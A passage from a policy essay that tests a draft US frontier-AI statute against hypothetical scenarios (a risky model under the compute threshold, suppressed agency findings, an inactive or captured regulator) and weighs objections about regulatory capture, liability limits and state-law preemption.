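The first test case is a dangerous model below the computation threshold. Larkfield, the developer in the judicial review example, trains a new model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company's own tests show that the model is unusually good at helping novices with virology. Under the July bill this is not a frontier model, so the Secretary could not issue an emergency order about it. Under the draft, the agency could lower the threshold or cover the model because of its test results, and those results would cross a tripwire.

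The draft works here only if the agency hears about the model. Larkfield already reports to the agency, so for it, a rule requiring covered developers to test everything they plan to release would be enough. But an unknown start-up could still publish a model for anyone to download, and no order could recall it afterward. If the agency covered every small company to prevent this, it would spend most of its time on harmless models, and David Sacks's complaint about burdens on small developers would be justified.

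Suppose next that a new government wants the agency's findings withheld. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss anyone who insists on publishing them. But he can't repeal the legal deadline for publishing, so each missing report would be a visible breach of the law, unlike the testing centre's private pause in June 2026.

A determined government could still black out most of each report on security grounds, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that judges would be reluctant to overrule it. It could also run weaker tests and publish the results on time. Congress would still receive the blacked-out details, and in this example the new government's opponents might control one chamber. The draft makes suppression slower and more embarrassing, which is probably the most a statute can do.

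The last case is a regulator that never acts. The July bill provides that the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so under *Heckler v. Chaney* a court would almost certainly refuse to review a decision not to issue one. Under the draft, if the regulator does nothing, models below every tripwire can go on sale after 30 days, and models above any tripwire stay off the market until someone signs a decision. These defaults apply even if the President dismisses so many officials that the agency can't meet, as happened at the National Labor Relations Board.

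An agency that approves everything is a worse problem than an inactive one. It could accept weak safeguards with two paragraphs of standard wording, or quietly raise the tripwires until nothing crosses them. A judge could send back an approval that gave no real reasons, but only if a plaintiff with standing sued in time. The draft should also require the agency to hold a public comment period before it raises a tripwire, but let it lower one immediately. Developers would reasonably object that this favours strictness, so a lowered tripwire should lapse after a few months unless the agency justifies it through a public comment period.

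### Objections

Some critics think Congress should not create a regulator at all. Economists in Stigler's tradition expect the largest developers to end up controlling it, and they can point to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which shut out new airlines for decades. Others worry more about politicians, because a President who can dismiss the agency's head and delay a product worth billions could make demands about the product's output. The FCC's treatment of Jimmy Kimmel's employer gives that fear some support.

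These critics are right about the danger, but it already exists without a new mandate. In June 2026 the government stopped two models with an export letter and delayed another with a request. Trahan has called the present arrangements "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", as Whitford (2026) reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*. Officials frightened by a model will use whatever law they can find. According to Hashim and colleagues, on 4 December the White House's Super Intelligence Force was giving developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, with no statute defining what the auditors should check.

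A more practical version of the objection is that lawmakers should pass narrower laws. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, which Lieu's office presents as a response to the June episode. Such a law seems worth having with or without a regulator, though someone must still decide when to shut a system down.

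Liability is the other main alternative, and it doesn't require an agency to predict anything. It fails for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. In the epidemic example, the loss is $100 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for only 1 percent of it. If the epidemic had a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the developer would face an expected bill of $1 billion for an expected harm of $100 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology still regards liability as the backstop that gives other duties their force, but adds that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

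Critics on the other side worry that a weak law would be worse than none. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and could forestall a stronger law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws. Both criticisms apply in part to the July bill, which ruled out other federal powers and several kinds of state law in exchange for an emergency power that one political appointee might never use.

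The December bills have removed much of the conflict over state laws, but the bargain may well return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that paired a federal power to block models with an override of state laws. If a similar bargain is proposed, states should give up their own rules only in exchange for duties that bind the federal agency, and only for as long as those duties last.

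The hardest objection to answer is that the people who run the agency may matter more than its mandate. An able director might need only two of the nine clauses in the draft above, while a hostile one could get around most of them within a year. Landis would have told Congress to worry less about the text and more about appointments. Since *Slaughter*, however, Congress can't protect a good director from removal by the President, but it still controls the text. Of the December bills, MONITOR most needs a precise mandate because its licensing system would require officials to decide on every advanced release. If the test for those decisions were as open as "public interest", officials would have more power over AI developers than the FCC has ever had over broadcasters.
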